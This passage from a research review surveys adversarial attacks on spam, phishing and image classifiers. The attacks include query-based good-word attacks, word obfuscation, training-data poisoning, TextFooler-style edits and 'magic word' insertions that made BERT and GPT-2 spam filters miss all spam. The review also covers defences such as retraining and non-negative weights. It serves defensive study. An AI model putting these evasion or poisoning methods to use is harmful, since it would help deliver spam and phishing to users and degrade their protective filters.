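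Lowd and Meek found a faster method, which requires only an account behind the filter and a way to see which test messages it blocks. The attacker starts with one legitimate email and one spam email, and turns the first into the second one word at a time until the filter's label changes. The last two versions differ by a single word, so both are probably close to the threshold. The attacker takes the version labeled spam, adds a word from the dictionary, and submits it. If the filter accepts the email, the added word has a negative weight and goes on the list.

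This method finds good words but doesn't identify the best ones. To rank them, the attacker adds a spammy word to the test email and tries each good word again. Any good word that still gets the email through must outweigh the spammy one. The attacker can isolate the strongest good words by repeating this with different spammy words.

| How the attacker chooses words | Naive Bayes: words added | Naive Bayes: queries | Logistic regression: words added | Logistic regression: queries |
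|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, without feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Any good words found by querying | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Strongest words found by querying | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Each number of words is again how many it takes to get half of the blocked spam through. Whether an attack is worth nearly 70,000 queries depends on the target. Lowd and Meek suggest that 100,000 queries would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, while 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

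Without an attack, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when both filters were set to block 10% of legitimate mail. But it was much easier to fool once the attacker could send queries, because it gave a few words very large weights. On a scale where −1 is enough to get the median blocked spam through, its most negative word weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes. Stronger regularisation raised the number of words the attacker needed by 60% to 100%, but logistic regression was still easier to fool than naive Bayes.

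Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, also asked how close an attacker can get to the minimal perturbation for a particular spam email, meaning the fewest words that must be added or removed to get it past the filter. They proved that against any linear filter that registers only the presence of words, an attacker who sees only the filter's labels can always get within a factor of two of this minimum, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. The attacker starts with a legitimate email and treats it as a heavily edited version of the spam. The attacker then undoes an edit, or replaces two edits with one, whenever the filter still accepts the result. When neither step is possible, the email has at most twice as many edits as necessary.

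In simulations with a 23,000-word dictionary, the median result was 23 edits against naive Bayes and 10 against logistic regression. At least half the results were within 17% of the minimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50%. The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for logistic regression. Restricting the search to 1,000 common words cut these to 25,000 and 10,000 but added a few edits. The attack couldn't start in 16% of the naive Bayes runs and 28% of the logistic regression runs, because swapping words in the body never changed the label.

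### Disguising the incriminating words

A spammer can get rid of bad words instead of adding good ones. John Graham-Cumming was cataloguing such tricks, which change the word counts in different ways, in *The Spammer's Compendium* by January 2003.

| Edit | Effect on the word counts | Effect on a human reader |
|---|---|---|
| Adding innocent words | New words appear, and the counts of the spam words stay the same | The pitch is intact, but the padding may look odd |
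| Replacing a word with a synonym | One count falls and another rises | The meaning survives if the synonym fits the context |
| Misspelling a word, or using a look-alike letter from another alphabet | The known word disappears, and a token that may be new to the filter takes its place | The word is still readable |
| Splitting a word, as in "V i a g r a" | The known word disappears, and the counts of single letters rise | The word is still readable |
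| Sending the text as an image | All the words in the image disappear, leaving the headers, the link and the image code | The message is intact if the image loads |

*Uh-oh*, Computerworld's report on a talk by Graham-Cumming, noted that most recipients understand "V1agra" and "V i a g r a". Basic word-blocking software may not recognize these spellings.

Disguising a word doesn't work for long, because a filter that keeps learning soon has counts for the disguised word too. In Graham's filter, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, so the misspelling raised the word's weight in log-odds from about 4.2 to 8.5. The gap would be smaller for most people, because much of Graham's legitimate mail was about spam and mentioned Viagra. Even a letter S standing alone in the subject line had a spam probability of 0.94, since legitimate emails rarely contain broken words. Graham-Cumming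 made POPFile use disguises directly as evidence by adding "pseudo-words" to its counts for features such as an obfuscated spam word. Together with better parsing, the pseudo-words brought its accuracy to over 99.8%.

Graham thought the only way of removing bad words that was likely to work was to rewrite the pitch in less spammy language, but he doubted that this would be worthwhile. A mortgage advertisement can hardly avoid words like "refinance" and "lenders", and each euphemism works only until other spammers adopt it. He also thought that blander emails would attract fewer customers. Finally, he argued that spammers would have to rewrite their emails by hand, since automating the work "would take AI". Language models can now do it cheaply, so that argument no longer holds.

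### Filtering as a game

Filter designers could also try to predict the attack. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own penalties. In the paper's experiments, the adversary gained 20 points for every spam email that got through and lost one point for each word added, so adding more than 20 words was never worthwhile. The adversary finds the set of changes that loses the fewest points while getting an email past an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and sends the email unchanged if those changes would lose too many.

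The classifier then computes its best reply. For an email x′, it needs the probability that a spammer would send exactly x′, which is

P(x′ after attack, given spam) = Σ P(x given spam),

where the sum runs over every original spam email x that the adversary would turn into x′, including x′ itself if the adversary would leave it alone. An email that is only just on the legitimate side of the threshold, and that contains some of the most useful innocent words, is therefore suspicious. An ordinary filter would accept it.

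Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam emails sent to the list. Without an attack, naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam emails. When the adversary could add up to 20 words, naive Bayes missed all 481, while the classifier designed to account for the attack missed only 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. The new classifier did worse against synonyms, missing 164 spam emails when the adversary could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database. Naive Bayes missed 408 under the same attack.

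These figures are for an adversary who behaves exactly as the classifier predicts. Lowd and Meek called the assumptions unrealistic because the attacker must know the original filter completely, play the best strategy against it, and be unaware that the filter has changed. A spammer who added even a few more words than necessary would depart from the predicted behaviour.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the adversary and the classifier keep responding to each other, they never reached a stable state. The adversary added the best innocent words to spam, which made those words common in spam and no longer useful for disguising it. The adversary then dropped them, they became rare in spam again, and two rounds later they were back among the best words. The classifier's performance alternated between two levels, both well above that of plain naive Bayes.

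### Retraining, and attacks on the training data

The simplest defence is to retrain the filter often, so that words spammers overuse stop counting as innocent. To test this, Lowd and Meek added up to 100 words to each spam email, drawn from lists they had found by querying the filters. The list of strongest words cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by 99.9% for logistic regression. After being retrained on 5,000 messages in which the spam carried such words, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, with differences of less than 1.5%. Lowd and Meek describe the experiment as preliminary, and the defence works only if the filter's owners can retrain it faster than spammers can find new words.

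Retraining also lets an attacker tamper with what the filter learns, which is poisoning rather than evasion. (Writers on spam at the time often used "poisoning" for both.) Guillion and Graham-Cumming sent POPFile three spam emails that repeated the words "thanks", "next" and "end" a thousand times each. POPFile let them through, and the user then marked them as spam. After that, the three words counted so strongly as evidence of spam that POPFile began to block a harmless email saying "thanks for your mail".

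Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, poisoned SpamBayes's training data on a larger scale. Their attack emails contained up to 90,000 words from online discussions. When these emails made up 1% of the training messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, enough that most users would probably switch the filter off. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack because the emails were so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained over six times as many words as all the genuine mail together.

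A more focused attack blocks one particular email, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to include. With 300 attack emails, guessing 30% of each target's words was enough to change the label of 60% of the targets. Nelson and colleagues detected all the large dictionary emails, without rejecting any ordinary spam, by measuring how much each message harmed the filter when added to a small training set. This method failed against the focused attack because those emails affect only the classification of a message that hasn't arrived yet.

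Graham-Cumming tried to weaken a filter by flooding it with spam emails that each contained one random string, which lowers the probability of every real spam word. He needed 341,700 extra emails to get 101 spam messages through. He concluded that the attacks known in 2006 were real but either impractical or easy to defeat. Nelson and colleagues' results two years later suggest that he was too optimistic about filters that train on everything they receive.

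### Separating the padding from the pitch

Good-word attacks work because the filter combines the scores of all the words in an email into one total. Graham suggested in 2003 that filters might check whether the spammy words occur close together, or score part of the email separately. Researchers later used a similar idea in multiple-instance learning, which splits each email into parts and treats the whole email as spam if any part looks like spam. A paragraph of innocent words then can't cancel out a sales pitch in another part. In tests, such filters withstood good-word attacks better than both ordinary Bayesian filters and the same kind of learner applied to whole emails. The protection depends on how the program splits the email, since an attacker may be able to mix innocent words into every part.

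### Weights that can't be negative

A more drastic defence is to have no good words, so that no word can lower an email's spam score. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained classifiers whose weights can't fall below zero. After each training step, the program resets any negative weight to zero. In a logistic regression filter with the score w·x + b, every weight wⱼ is then at least zero, as is every word count xⱼ. The constant b has to be negative, or the filter would label everything as spam. It labels an email as spam when the weighted word counts add up to at least |b|.

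Adding a word cannot lower this total, even if the attacker knows every weight. In the earlier example, the innocent words would have a weight of 0 instead of −0.9, so adding any number of them would make no difference. In Fleshman and colleagues' spam test, none of the attacks succeeded, although the attacker had full knowledge of the filter and could add any words.

The guarantee requires that adding one word doesn't lower the value of another. Filters often divide word counts by the length of the email, so padding the email lowers the value of every spam word. Such a filter could be open to good-word attacks even if none of its weights were negative.

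The drawback is that the filter can no longer use evidence that an email is legitimate. Innocent words still help to set the threshold during training, but they don't affect a new email's score. If a colleague's email mentions a mortgage, the colleague's name and the project it discusses can't offset that word. Graham's article on spam got through his filter only because its innocent words outweighed the spam words, so a filter with this constraint might well have blocked it. Fleshman and colleagues expect some loss of accuracy on most problems, but consider it acceptable when an attacker would otherwise reduce the filter's accuracy to almost nothing.

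The constraint doesn't stop a spammer from removing or disguising words. The spammer can still lower the total by misspelling "Viagra" in a way the filter has never seen, using a milder synonym, or moving the text into an image. Fleshman and colleagues accept this limit but argue that the defence is valuable because it forces attackers to use more laborious methods.

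## Do word-count classifiers or transformers hold up better under attack?

Many newer spam and phishing filters are transformers, deep networks that process a text as a sequence and represent each word according to the words around it. BERT, which Google published in 2018, became a standard transformer for classifying text, and DistilBERT is a smaller, faster version. Engineers train such a model on a lot of general text, then fine-tune it on labelled examples, such as emails labelled as phishing or legitimate.

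Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether transformers, which use context, are harder to fool than word-count classifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection* (Ahmed and Pourmoafi, 2026) found that a word-count classifier and DistilBERT did equally badly on manipulated emails. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026) found that disguised characters almost completely disabled two word-count classifiers but did far less damage to two transformers. The studies used very different attacks, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

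### How a program attacks a text classifier

The good-word attacks on early filters added words to a spam email. Later attacks mostly alter the words that are already there, and a program chooses the edits. It starts by estimating how much each word matters:

importance of a word = F(text) − F(text without the word),

where F is the classifier's confidence in the correct label. The program then works through the words from the most important to the least. For each word it tries several edits, keeps the one that lowers F the most, and stops once the label changes. It needs only the classifier's confidence scores, so it works as a black-box attack on any kind of model. Against a linear classifier that counts words, the ranking amounts to sorting the words in the text by their contribution to the score. Against a transformer, changing one word can alter the importance of all the others.

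The best-known attack programs make different kinds of edits. DeepWordBug inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters. TextFooler replaces whole words. According to *Breaking BERT* (2025), each replacement must resemble the original word and be the same part of speech, and the text must keep a similar meaning. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) introduced a program of the same name that edits both characters and words. It can put a space inside a word, delete a letter, swap two neighbouring letters, use a look-alike such as "0" for "o", or substitute a related word. Li and colleagues also checked that people could still understand the altered texts. Paid online workers gave 94.9% of them their original label, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered texts.

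### Comparisons before 2026

Li and colleagues used TextBugger to attack logistic regression and two deep networks, a convolutional network and an LSTM, which processes words one after another. They had full access to each model. The table gives the share of attacks that changed the label.

| Texts | Logistic regression | Convolutional network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 92.7% | 85.1% | 80.2% |
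| Long film reviews | 95.2% | 90.5% | 86.7% |
| Toxic comments | 92.3% | 82.5% | 94.8% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the linear model was more susceptible than the deep ones, but that is true of the film reviews and not of the toxic comments. The attack worked very well on all three models, whereas changing a random 10% of the words fooled none of them more than 2.7% of the time.

All three of these models received word embeddings rather than word counts. Each embedding was a list of 300 numbers, and words with related uses had similar lists. A word without an embedding got small random numbers, so a misspelt word added some noise to the input, whereas a word-count classifier would have dropped it.

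Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, also used embeddings, averaging them over each email. They let DeepWordBug make up to 30 character edits to each of about 500 phishing emails, a generous budget for emails averaging 31 words. Logistic regression's accuracy fell from 88% to 3%, and that of a neural network with one hidden layer fell from 92% to 29%. But the neural network lost nearly all of its advantage when they trained both models on emails whose spelling a program had corrected. The attack then left logistic regression at 2% and the neural network at 5%.

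### Equal accuracy on 275 manipulated emails

Ahmed and Pourmoafi's study comes closer to a direct test. They combined six public collections into 82,255 emails, about half of them phishing, and set a fifth aside for testing. Their word-count classifier was a logistic regression on the TF-IDF values of 20,000 words and two-word phrases. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on 50,000 of the same 65,804 training emails because their hardware couldn't handle them all. On the ordinary test emails, logistic regression was 98.59% accurate and DistilBERT 99.04%.

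They then tested both models on 275 emails from *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection Models* (Gholampour and Verma, 2023). Gholampour and Verma had altered the emails with TextFooler, DeepWordBug and two programs that edit words. Logistic regression classified 64.00% of them correctly and DistilBERT 63.64%, a difference of one email.

Both models misclassified the same 75 emails. Logistic regression alone was wrong on another 24, and DistilBERT alone on another 25. If the errors had been unrelated, the models would have shared only about 36, which means many emails were hard for both. The difference in accuracy depends on the 49 emails that only one model got right. Because the sample is small, that difference has a margin of error of about plus or minus five percentage points.

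The models relied on different words when making these similar errors. Ahmed and Pourmoafi used LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction. For logistic regression, the top words included "click", "account", "http" and "thanks". DistilBERT's evidence was spread more widely, across names and words whose significance depends on context. The two models' lists of top-ranked features for the manipulated emails did not overlap. Ahmed and Pourmoafi suggest that the manipulations damaged both kinds of evidence.

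A simpler possibility is that the emails were unfamiliar to the models even before anyone manipulated them. Ahmed and Pourmoafi didn't score the original versions of the 275 emails, so the 35-point drop combines the effect of the attack with the effect of a new source. Their test on 5,000 synthetic phishing emails from Gholampour and Verma gives some idea of how the two effects compare, because a program generated those emails without trying to evade a filter.

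| Test emails | Logistic regression: phishing caught | Logistic regression: legitimate mail accepted | DistilBERT: phishing caught | DistilBERT: legitimate mail accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test emails | 98.7% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Synthetic phishing | 85.0% | none in the set | 89.0% | none in the set |
| Manipulated emails | 87.1% | 30.4% | 90.8% | 24.1% |

Both models caught slightly more of the manipulated phishing than of the synthetic phishing. The synthetic emails are an imperfect baseline, but there is no sign here that the manipulation itself helped phishing get through. Nearly all the damage was to legitimate mail. Logistic regression flagged 78 of the 112 legitimate emails as phishing, and DistilBERT flagged 85. A filter that flagged every email would have scored 59% on this set, only five points below either model. So many false alarms would make a filter unusable,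 but they wouldn't help an attacker deliver a phishing email.

A change of source can cause losses this large. Pajola, Caripoti and colleagues (2025), in *E-PhishGen*, trained classifiers on one email collection and tested them on others, without any attack. They report F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged emails that are phishing) and recall (the share of phishing emails flagged) into a number between 0 and 1. Logistic regression on TF-IDF values, trained on a 2008 collection, scored 0.98 on new emails from that collection and 0.32 on emails from another. DistilBERT's score fell from 1.00 to 0.67.

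Pooling several collections, as Ahmed and Pourmoafi did, can help. When Pajola and colleagues trained on seven collections and tested on the eighth, logistic regression scored between 0.88 and 0.95, while DistilBERT ranged from 0.46 to 1.00. Some of the eight were variants of the same collection, so this test was easier than it sounds. Scoring the 275 emails in their original form would show how much of the drop the attack caused.

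The test was also mild because Gholampour and Verma made the edits before either of these models existed, so the attack programs never searched for the weak points of this logistic regression or this DistilBERT. The tie shows that two quite different models can have similar trouble with the same odd emails, but it is little evidence of how they would compare if an attacker tailored the edits to each.

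### Unequal losses on text messages

Chiuseni and colleagues studied smishing, which is phishing by text message, in a collection of 27,037 messages in English and Swahili. They compared two tree ensembles that use TF-IDF features (a random forest and XGBoost), a deep network that combines convolutional and LSTM layers, and two transformers trained on many languages, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa. They measured the damage with a robustness degradation ratio:

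RDR = (F1 on clean messages − F1 on altered messages) / F1 on clean messages.

A ratio of 0 means that the attack had no effect, and a ratio of 1 means that it reduced the F1 score to zero. Dividing by the clean score allows comparison between models with different clean scores, although here they were all between 0.89 and 0.96.

Chiuseni and colleagues used Gemini, Google's language model, to alter the messages in three ways. Character obfuscation replaces letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, inserts invisible characters or misspells words. Structural perturbation adds or removes spaces and changes punctuation. Code-switching translates key phrases between English and Swahili. The table shows the share of its F1 score that each model lost at the highest of three intensities.

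| Model | Character obfuscation | Structural perturbation | Code-switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on TF-IDF | 95% | 89% | 70% |
| XGBoost on TF-IDF | 99% | 91% | 25% |
| Convolutional network with LSTM | 49% | 72% | 27% |
| mBERT | 15% | 32% | 3% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 23% | 35% | 5% |

At the lowest intensity, no model lost more than 6% under any attack. The tree models' losses rose steeply at higher intensities, and at the highest intensity of character obfuscation they detected hardly any malicious messages.

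The two groups faced different attacks. For the tree models and the convolutional network, Gemini altered messages without information about the model. For the transformers, the attack changed only the 3, 6 or 10 tokens that received the most attention, a set of internal weights that roughly indicates which tokens influence the result. This difference probably doesn't explain the gap. Chiuseni and colleagues first tried the untargeted attacks on the transformers, and those lowered the F1 score by less than 3% at every intensity, so the gap would have been wider if every model had faced untargeted attacks.

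The transformers' losses of 15% to 35% are a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Chiuseni and colleagues' attack used attention to find the words that matter, which they acknowledge is unreliable, and it never checked whether an edit had lowered the model's confidence. TextFooler and TextBugger check after every edit, and BERT does much worse against them.

The test set contained only about 71 malicious messages, which is enough to distinguish a 95% loss from a 15% loss but not to rank the transformers. Under character obfuscation, the gap between mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa is about six messages if neither raised false alarms. Chiuseni and colleagues' significance test for the overall difference (p = 0.0024) overstates the certainty because it treats the 15 combinations of model and attack as independent observations, even though every model classified versions of the same few messages.

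A second test of text-message filters had a similar result. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a random forest, an SVM and another tree ensemble all fell below 20% accuracy under every attack. BERT withstood visible changes to the text well, but its accuracy dropped to 41.3% in the worst case.

### Whole words and word pieces

A classifier with a whole-word vocabulary ignores an unfamiliar token such as "acc0unt", so it loses the evidence that "account" would have provided. Suppose a linear filter gives weights of 1.5 to "account", 2.0 to "suspended", 1.2 to "click" and 1.3 to "verify", and has a constant of −2. A message containing each word once scores 4.0, which is a 98% probability of phishing. If the sender disguises only "account", the score falls to 2.5 and the probability to 92%. If the sender disguises all four words, the score falls to −2 and the probability to 12%. The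 remaining words keep the probability high until the sender has disguised most of the incriminating ones. The tree models in Chiuseni and colleagues' study aren't linear, but they showed the same pattern, with almost no losses at low intensity and near-total failure at high intensity.

Disguising words can remove evidence of phishing without adding evidence that a message is legitimate. Once all the telling words are gone, the classifier falls back on its default label. Only 1.3% of the text messages were malicious, so a model trained on them will call such a message legitimate. In Ahmed and Pourmoafi's training data, 52% of the emails were phishing, so the starting odds were close to even. This may be one reason manipulated phishing emails still got caught in their study.

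A transformer's tokenizer breaks an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces it knows, called subwords, so "acc0unt" might become "acc", "0" and "unt". These pieces carry some information about the original word, and the surrounding words carry more. Altered spacing does more damage, because the tokenizer normally splits text at spaces before it looks for subwords. This fits the finding that structural perturbation hurt both transformers more than character obfuscation did.

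Translation works differently. A word-count classifier treats "account" and its Swahili equivalent, "akaunti", as unrelated features, and a word that was rare in the malicious training messages will have little weight. A transformer trained on many languages represents equivalent phrases in similar ways, so a translated phrase still counts as evidence that the message is malicious.

Chiuseni and colleagues attribute the gap to these differences in vocabulary and training, but their experiment doesn't isolate them, because the transformers also had more layers and far more training text. The convolutional network with LSTM layers provides a partial check, since it is deep and sensitive to word order but has a whole-word vocabulary. Under character obfuscation and structural perturbation, it lost less than the tree models but much more than the transformers. So depth and context seem to help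 somewhat, and word pieces and multilingual training probably explain much of the remaining gap. A cleaner experiment would train the same network twice, once on whole words and once on word pieces.

### What could cleaning up the text restore?

If the vocabulary is the problem, a word-count classifier might recover much of its accuracy without becoming a deep network. Chiuseni and colleagues proposed several fixes but didn't test any.

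One defence is Unicode normalisation, which converts different encodings of a character into a single form. The standard versions convert some variants, such as the wide Latin letters in East Asian fonts, but not the Cyrillic "а", because it is a separate letter from the Latin "a". A filter would also need a table of look-alikes and a rule for deleting invisible characters. With those additions, it could undo most substitutions exactly and restore the disguised words' full weight. It would not help with ordinary misspellings, synonyms or translations.

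Another repair is to count character n-grams, which are short overlapping strings of letters, in addition to words. "Account" contains five three-letter strings: "acc", "cco", "cou", "oun" and "unt". Writing "acc0unt" keeps only the first and last, while inserting a space, as in "acc ount", keeps three. Spacing out every letter or replacing all of them with look-alikes leaves none, so n-grams help most against light edits. Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested seven hate-speech detectors in *All You Need is "Love"*. Typos, altered word boundaries and added harmless words fooled all of them, but models that used character features consistently resisted the attacks better than models that used words.

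Spelling correction can undo misspellings that normalisation can't. Kulal and colleagues corrected the spelling in the phishing emails that DeepWordBug had used to fool their classifiers, and separated words that had run together. Logistic regression then labelled 94% of the emails correctly, and the neural network 89%. However, DeepWordBug had chosen its edits without the correction step in place. An attacker who knew about that step could look for misspellings that a program corrects to the wrong word, or avoid misspellings. When Li and colleagues put a commercial spelling checker in front of Google's toxicity detector, TextBugger's success rate fell from 60% to 36%. The checker undid fewer than 10% of the word substitutions.

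Normalising text can also remove useful evidence. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) describes a spam message whose original version DistilBERT missed, giving it a spam probability near 0. Replacing some letters with look-alikes raised the probability to nearly 1, so the look-alikes were themselves evidence of spam, as "V1agra" was in Graham's filter. Normalising the text brought the probability back to nearly 0.

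### The answer for each kind of attack

There is little evidence that transformers withstand synonym attacks better than word-count classifiers do. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on sentences from film reviews from 91.5% to 6.6%, using about 90 queries per sentence. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports that three word-level attacks substantially reduced the accuracy of BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM. The most effective attack changed about a fifth of the words in the texts it used against BERT, so those texts may not have kept their meaning. Dalvi and colleagues' synonym attack on naive Bayes showed that word-count filters are vulnerable too, but it used different texts and limits on the attacker from the BERT experiments, so the results can't establish which kind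 of model is more vulnerable.

Added words can defeat both. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) identified "magic words" that push a filter towards the legitimate label. Inserting these words or similar sentences at the start of each spam email made filters built on BERT and on GPT-2, an early language model, miss all the spam. The attack was weaker when the added text came later in the email. Position would make no difference to a word-count classifier, so a transformer's sensitivity to order may give it some protection, but a spammer can put the added text first. In Hummel and colleagues' small test, a short, fixed ending such as "Thanks for your time" got none of the examples past DistilBERT, so the choice and number of words matter as well.

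GPT-2 is far weaker than current language models, which can filter emails without any training on labelled examples. Pajola and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, both since replaced by newer models, to identify phishing. Both had F1 scores of at least 0.86 on seven of the eight collections and about 0.55 on the eighth, which may contain labelling errors. Pajola and colleagues didn't attack either model, so their results don't show whether either is harder to fool than BERT.

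Transformers have the clearest advantage when the attacker changes characters without feedback from the model. Even then, the damage to a word-count filter depends on how much of the message the attacker disguises. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) summarises an experiment on naive Bayes and SVM filters in which obfuscation had only a limited effect, while adding or substituting words greatly reduced accuracy. The transformers' advantage shrinks when the attacker can query the transformer. TextBugger, which mixes character and word edits, cut BERT's accuracy on the film-review sentences to 28.1%. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) introduced Charmer, which edits only characters. Against ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, Charmer succeeded more often than any of the rival attacks, including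 those that replace whole words.

When the attack was translation, the multilingual transformers lost at most 5% of their F1 score, while the tree models lost between 25% and 70%. The transformers' advantage comes from training on many languages, so a transformer trained only on English might not have it. A word-count classifier could also learn weights for the Swahili phrases if it had enough malicious messages in Swahili, but Chiuseni and colleagues had only 356 malicious messages in both languages combined.

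## How are image classifiers that count local features fooled?

An image classifier that counts visual words adds up separate pieces of evidence, as a spam filter does, but an attacker has to edit pixels and can't change the counts directly. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) explains that with spam emails and PDF files, an attacker can work out the ideal feature values and then build a file that has them. With other feature extractors, it is hard to find an input that produces the chosen values. For these cases, the paper suggests altering the real object a little at each step, so that its features stay as close as possible to the path the attack should follow.

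### What rounding removes and what it lets through

Hand-designed features are meant to discard detail. HOG might reduce a cell of 64 pixels to six numbers, one for each range of edge directions. Turning an edge by two degrees usually leaves it in the same range. A visual-word classifier then discards more detail by replacing each descriptor with a visual word.

Some researchers expect local features to make a classifier harder to fool. *SIFT-Graph* (2025) argues that SIFT descriptors stay fairly stable under small changes that strongly affect a deep network. Siddique, Browne and Grimshaw (2023), in *Lateralized Learning for Multi-Class Visual Classification Tasks*, chose SIFT and HOG features partly because they resist noise. Their system beat deep networks on adversarial images by 1.36% to 49.22%. However, it also analyses each image in parts and as a whole, so the result doesn't show what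 the features contributed.

Rounding protects a patch only if its descriptor is far from the border between two visual words. Suppose an image has 1,000 patches and 50 are near such a border. If the attacker can make each of the 50 switch to a word that lowers the score by 0.1, the score falls by 5. Random noise would also switch some patches, but the effects would mostly cancel, as they do in a linear classifier on pixels.

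*DescOver* (2026) notes that SIFT interpolates between its bins, so an edge whose direction falls between two bins counts partly towards each. Small changes to the pixels therefore cause small changes in the descriptor instead of sudden jumps, and an attacker can measure these changes and add them up. The sudden jump comes later, when the program matches the descriptor to the nearest visual word.

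Flat areas are another weak point. Edge descriptors depend on differences between nearby pixels, and an attacker who raises one pixel by 8/255 and lowers another by the same amount changes their difference by 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range. This hardly matters next to a strong edge, but in a clear sky it may create the strongest edge in the cell. Descriptors usually divide each histogram by its overall strength to cancel out differences in lighting, which also magnifies faint edges.

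The jumps also make gradient attacks unreliable. Until a patch switches to another visual word, the score doesn't change, so the gradient is zero. PGD would therefore fail against many visual-word classifiers even if they were easy to fool. Attackers have used other methods, including tampering with the points that SIFT describes, searching by trial and error, and reusing perturbations computed on a neural network.

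### Removing and inserting keypoints

SIFT normally describes an image only around distinctive points, called keypoints. To find them, it blurs the image by two slightly different amounts, subtracts one result from the other, and looks for places where the difference is higher or lower than everywhere nearby. In 2009, Hsu, Lu and Pei proposed erasing a keypoint by adding a small pattern that makes the peak equal to its highest neighbour, so that SIFT no longer describes the image around that point.

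Do, Kijak and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT*, tested an attack that deletes keypoints on an image search engine that used SIFT to find copies among 100,000 photographs. They attacked 1,000 of the photographs at seven strengths, and the search engine still found the original of every one. On average, the strongest attack deleted 871 of a photograph's 1,034 keypoints (84%), but it also created 605 new ones, which made up 79% of the keypoints in the altered photograph. The new keypoints were close to the old ones, so their descriptors covered nearly the same pixels and were easy to match.

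The same team soon found attacks that worked. *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems* reports that removing keypoints while forging new ones hid images from such a search engine. *Enlarging hacker's toolbox* describes an attack on the orientation that SIFT assigns to each keypoint. SIFT measures edge directions relative to this orientation, so changing it can change the whole descriptor. The conference talk *Fooling Image Search Engine* reports evading Google Image Search by removing and inserting keypoints, without access to the search engine's internals.

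Forgery detectors are also vulnerable. *Removal and injection of keypoints for SIFT-based copy-move counter-forensics* (2013) describes an attack on a program that detects when someone has copied part of a picture and pasted it elsewhere in it. The program reports a forgery if it finds at least four matching pairs of keypoints. The attack first removes keypoints from the pasted area with light blurring, then uses stronger edits where keypoints survive. Because a textured area with no keypoints would look suspicious, it then inserts false ones with different descriptors. After the attack, a copied church window in one test picture produced no matches, and a copied statue in another produced three, one below the threshold.

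These attacks don't carry over directly to classifiers. A search engine or forgery detector has to match particular keypoints, while a visual-word classifier needs only roughly the right counts. Many visual-word classifiers also take patches from a regular grid, so an attacker can't make them skip a patch by erasing a keypoint. The attacker can still change the patches' descriptors, but that requires a different attack.

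### The same perturbation on different features

Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?*, compared neural and hand-designed features in image search. They changed the pixels in photographs of Oxford buildings to push a deep network's features as far as possible from their original values, then used the photographs as queries in four search systems, each based on different features. Among these features, GIST describes the overall layout of a scene, and CEDD combines colour and texture. The scores in the table are mean average precision, which is 100 if every relevant picture ranks above every irrelevant one.

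| Query image | Deep network | SIFT visual words | GIST | CEDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.42 | 51.59 | 19.29 | 10.77 |
| Perturbed to mislead the deep network | 2.31 | 44.05 | 14.71 | 2.54 |
| SIFT keypoints removed and inserted | not reported | 42.21 | 18.58 | 10.67 |
| Random noise | 71.45 | not reported | 14.71 | 10.68 |

The perturbation lowered the deep network's score by 97% and the SIFT system's by 15%. The attack targeted the deep network and reached SIFT only by transfer, so these figures don't show that SIFT was six times as robust. The attack designed for SIFT lowered its score by 18%, though with less visible damage to the photographs. Two methods that only removed keypoints had almost no effect, but combining one of them with local smoothing lowered the score to 46.90. None of these attacks searched for the pixel changes that would hurt the SIFT system most, so an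 attack that did could lower its score much further.

The GIST result shows why a transfer experiment needs a random-noise control. Noise with a similar visual effect lowered GIST's score exactly as much as the crafted perturbation. Without the noise test, one might have concluded that GIST shared a specific weakness with the deep network. CEDD, by contrast, lost three quarters of its score to the perturbation but almost nothing to noise.

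### Searching with yes-or-no answers

An attacker can avoid gradients by changing an image at random and keeping the changes that help. *Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (McCoyd and Wagner, 2016) used this method against the Viola-Jones face detector, then the industry standard. Viola-Jones compares the average brightness of neighbouring rectangles with learned thresholds, and outputs only whether a region contains a face.

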